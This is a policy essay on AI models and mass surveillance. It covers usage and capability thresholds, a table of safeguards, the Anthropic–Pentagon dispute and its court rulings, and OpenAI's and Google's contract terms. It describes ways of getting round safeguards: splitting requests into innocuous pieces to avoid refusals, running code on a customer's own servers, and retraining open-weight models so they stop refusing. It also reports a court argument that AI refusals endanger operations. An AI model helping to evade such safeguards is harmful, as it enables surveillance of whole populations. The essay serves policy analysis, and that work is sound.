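A stadium operator has 400 cameras, 60,000 spectators per match and a list of 300 banned fans. If it compares faces with the list and discards those that don't match, it stays below the usage threshold. If it also connects its database of 250,000 ticket buyers and logs who came with whom, it crosses the threshold. Some people could reasonably object that scanning every face is already surveillance without suspicion, but a stadium can't imprison anyone, and a developer can address the scanning through an ordinary usage policy.

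An interior ministry with phone and identity records for 30 million people would easily cross the draft threshold if it connected those records to the model. It could avoid crossing it by asking the model only to write the software and running that software on its own computers. The consultant in Mali may have needed little more than that. The developer could extend the draft to cover building such systems, but it would then have to recognise the software's purpose from its code, which models failed to do in Hall's hardest tests. A capability threshold helps more here, because the developer would know before release that the model was good at this work and could check customers before they started.

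The last case is a data broker that holds records on 200 million adults and uses a model to match phone locations to names. The broker crosses the usage threshold, but the capability draft specifies a state as the actor, so it does not cover a broker that might sell to one. The usage draft is also too broad, because it includes credit bureaus, which score most adults in some countries, legally and often usefully. The developer would have to exempt regulated credit scoring or lose many legitimate customers.

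The two drafts work better together. The capability test could determine which models need safeguards, and the usage test could determine which customers those safeguards apply to.

### Which safeguard stops whom

| Safeguard | Most likely to stop | Least likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A private group that states its purpose | An engineer who asks for one ordinary piece of code at a time |
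| Account monitoring | A contractor or agency using commercial accounts | A government running the model on its own classified network |
| Customer checks | A front company, or a ministry with a record of repression | An agency in a democracy, which would pass |
| Contract terms | A broker or stadium that fears being sued | A ministry whose government controls the courts |
| Audit rights | A company that keeps more data than it admits | An intelligence service that can classify its records |
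| Protection of model weights | A state that would steal the model | Anyone content with an open-weight model |

Account monitoring has the best record so far, since it is how Anthropic and OpenAI found their documented cases. Developers could check the volume of requests as well as their content. An account that asks about 3,000 different people in a month deserves a closer look even if each request seems harmless on its own. But a developer that searches its customers' work for signs of surveillance is itself reading a great deal of other people's data.

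Customer checks and audits would help most against the newcomer state, which might otherwise buy access through a reseller or a single consultant. A developer could ask who will use the system, how many people it will cover and who can inspect it, and refuse the sale if the answers are poor. Protecting the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) does little by itself, but it is necessary because a thief who had them could ignore every other safeguard in the table.

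Developers designed most of these measures with biological weapons and hacking in mind. In those cases the dangerous user is an outsider misusing a product, and the government is usually on the developer's side. But the actor most likely to carry out mass surveillance is a government that pays for the product and uses it as intended. Unlike a novice who wants a pathogen, a government can classify what it does, change the law that the contract refers to, or punish the supplier.

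### Anthropic and the Pentagon

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

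The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) makes clear that those two bans existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. The military version of Claude included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. It therefore could not use account monitoring, the safeguard that had worked best elsewhere.

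In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

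Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws. The day after Hegseth signed it, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote in an email to Anthropic's chief executive about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

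The Pentagon's main argument was that elected officials answer for military operations, so a supplier's terms should not restrict those operations more than the law does. Michael said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time to ask for an exception. The government also argued that it could no longer trust the company, which might tamper with future updates. But at a hearing in March, it conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update models on Pentagon systems without consent, S&P Global reported. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, made the democratic argument more persuasively. It said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

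Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Anthropic said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

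So both sides accepted that the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere. What they disputed in court was the punishment.

### The two rulings

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misapplied the first of the two laws, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She struck down the designation made under that law and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

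The challenge to the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability might be reason enough for the Pentagon to see a risk, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

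Those two judges upheld the designation on September 25. They found it reasonable for the Pentagon to label Anthropic a risk because the company would not lift its two bans, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Their opinion cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

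The rulings differ partly because they concern different laws, but they also treat safeguards differently. Lin asked whether Anthropic could or would sabotage its model, and found no reason to think so. The D.C. Circuit majority saw a danger in the restrictions themselves. On that view, the same product defect causes both refusals that prevent surveillance and refusals that ruin military operations.

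In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to have come by early December, so the second designation still stands. Congress might settle the matter first. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), the next defence appropriation bill would prohibit the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

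If the September ruling survives and Congress does nothing, an American developer that applied a surveillance threshold to the U.S. military could lose far more than the contract. Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the designation could cut the company's 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. A rule published in advance and applied to every customer would look less political than a contract clause defended in a public dispute. But it might not help much in court, because the D.C. Circuit accepted the refusal itself as a ground for the designation.

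The Pentagon also still had a model to use after the refusal. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI signed its own agreement on the day of Trump's order. It says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit, and that it protects them better. The table compares the terms as described in the court record, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Google's contract is classified, so its row relies on an anonymous source.

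| Company | Permitted use | Limit on domestic surveillance | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | A list of national security uses | No mass surveillance of Americans | The contract alone |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | Its own filters in the cloud, cleared staff, right to terminate |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | Not for domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" | No veto |

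Anthropic's wording was firmer, but OpenAI is better able to check how its model is used. OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers, where it can update its filters and see whether they are working, whereas Anthropic delivered a finished product. OpenAI's arrangement is the more useful template for a usage threshold, because a threshold that depends on how customers behave is worthless if the developer can't observe them.

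But filters depend on a definition of what to block, and OpenAI's was weak at first. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the original contract restricted only the monitoring of "private information", which left out data bought from brokers. After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause that covers "commercially acquired" personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Anthropic's public refusal probably helped bring about these changes by drawing attention to OpenAI's contract.

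The new clause prohibits "deliberate" tracking and says the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks what this means for Americans whose records turn up incidentally in a large dataset. If an analyst searches a billion phone locations for foreign agents, the model will process millions of Americans' movements without anyone intending to watch them. In July, Senator Warren's office (2026) warned that contracts with such prohibitions could still leave the Pentagon "significant leeway to conduct mass surveillance".

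OpenAI argues that the law already forbids the mass surveillance people fear. Its head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do it. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* answers that the US government has stretched the meaning of "legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programmes before. OpenAI did anticipate part of this problem. It says its contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the terms. That doesn't help if officials interpret today's laws permissively. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract, which would be hard to do in wartime after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

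The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it does not supply models with the "guardrails off". Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that Google and xAI had earlier removed some restrictions built into their models. By May 2026, seven companies had agreed to supply their technology to classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to DW.

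The surveillance limits in the table protect only Americans. A programme that monitored every resident of a foreign city would break none of them, though it would be mass surveillance by any ordinary definition. A developer that wanted its threshold to cover such a programme would be asking the Pentagon for more than Anthropic did.

### Models anyone can download

Reflection, one of the seven companies, is a start-up that makes open-source models. A government that runs such a model on its own servers doesn't need to negotiate over refusals or filters, because it can retrain the model not to refuse and leave out the filters.

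Nobody appears to have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at surveillance as a whole. The nearest evidence is Wen and Li's test of naming anonymous interviewees, in which two of the five best configurations used open-weight models, so the gap on that task may be close to zero.

Withholding the new frontier model from the invented city would delay its project by only about five weeks. The city's analysts needed 11 minutes per file with that model and 13 with a free open-weight one, so they would finish a million files in about 30 weeks with the first and 35 with the second. The frontier model still crosses the capability threshold in the sample draft, because that draft compares it with software that has no language model.

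This is a serious objection to a threshold whose only purpose is to keep surveillance tools from governments. If open-weight models were much worse at work that depends on the strongest agents, such as joining messy databases, the delay for that work would be longer. The delay would also recur with each new generation of models, so a government that could use only open models would always be somewhat behind, but a state that plans to monitor its people for decades can tolerate that.

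A threshold could still be useful in two other ways. First, developers that publish their own weights can't check customers or cancel accounts afterwards, so a test before release is their only chance to hold a model back. Second, a threshold could give legislators advance warning. Suppose a closed model lets 200 analysts profile a million people, and a free model can do the same a few months later. Publishing the closed model's result would warn legislators before the free model appeared. A few months is very short for passing a law, but legislatures could prepare one in advance that takes effect when a test produces a specified result.

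### Laws on use, exports and data

After the contract was amended, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. Laws can restrict surveillance regardless of which AI model is used, including a downloaded one.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules. It bans the indiscriminate scraping of facial images and prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as searching for missing people, preventing an imminent terrorist attack and finding suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use first. The missing-child search would therefore be legal with approval, but a ministry that used live face recognition to identify everyone at a demonstration would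 be breaking the law.

The Act exempts national security work no matter who does it, so a private contractor can rely on the exemption too. An interior ministry's police would have to follow the rules, but its domestic intelligence service might not. The bans also concentrate on biometric data and a few practices such as social scoring, and don't address using a model to identify the owner of an anonymous account from what they wrote. And because the Act governs the European market, it doesn't stop a European company from selling a prohibited system abroad.

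Export controls are meant for sales like that. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods requires licences for listed surveillance equipment, and lets authorities require one for unlisted items that a buyer may use for internal repression. However, it defines these items as products "specially designed" for covert surveillance, which covers a phone-interception system but not a general-purpose model. A customer who sends questions to a model on a foreign server also may not be importing anything in the usual sense. And Western controls can't stop Chinese companies, which already sell facial recognition abroad.

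In the United States, the largest gap concerns data that agencies buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's past phone locations from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't apply when they buy similar data on the open market. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to close the gap, but the bill lapsed without a Senate vote. OpenAI's amended contract restricts the use of bought data in a way that Congress did not, but only for OpenAI's model.

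A ban on buying data from brokers would restrain an American agency more than a threshold would, because it would remove the data that every model needs. It would also be simpler to enforce, since an auditor can check whether an agency paid a broker much more easily than whether an analyst "intentionally" monitored someone.

Warrant rules are, in principle, the strongest safeguard. To get a warrant, investigators normally have to give a court a reason to search a particular person or place, and mass surveillance is by definition surveillance without such a reason. If the law required a warrant before an agency could compile a file on anyone, the example city could compile files on its burglary suspects but not on all of its million residents. But existing warrant rules mostly govern how police obtain information, not what they do with information they already hold. A city that lawfully owns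 its footage and its address register may not need anyone's permission to use a model to link them.
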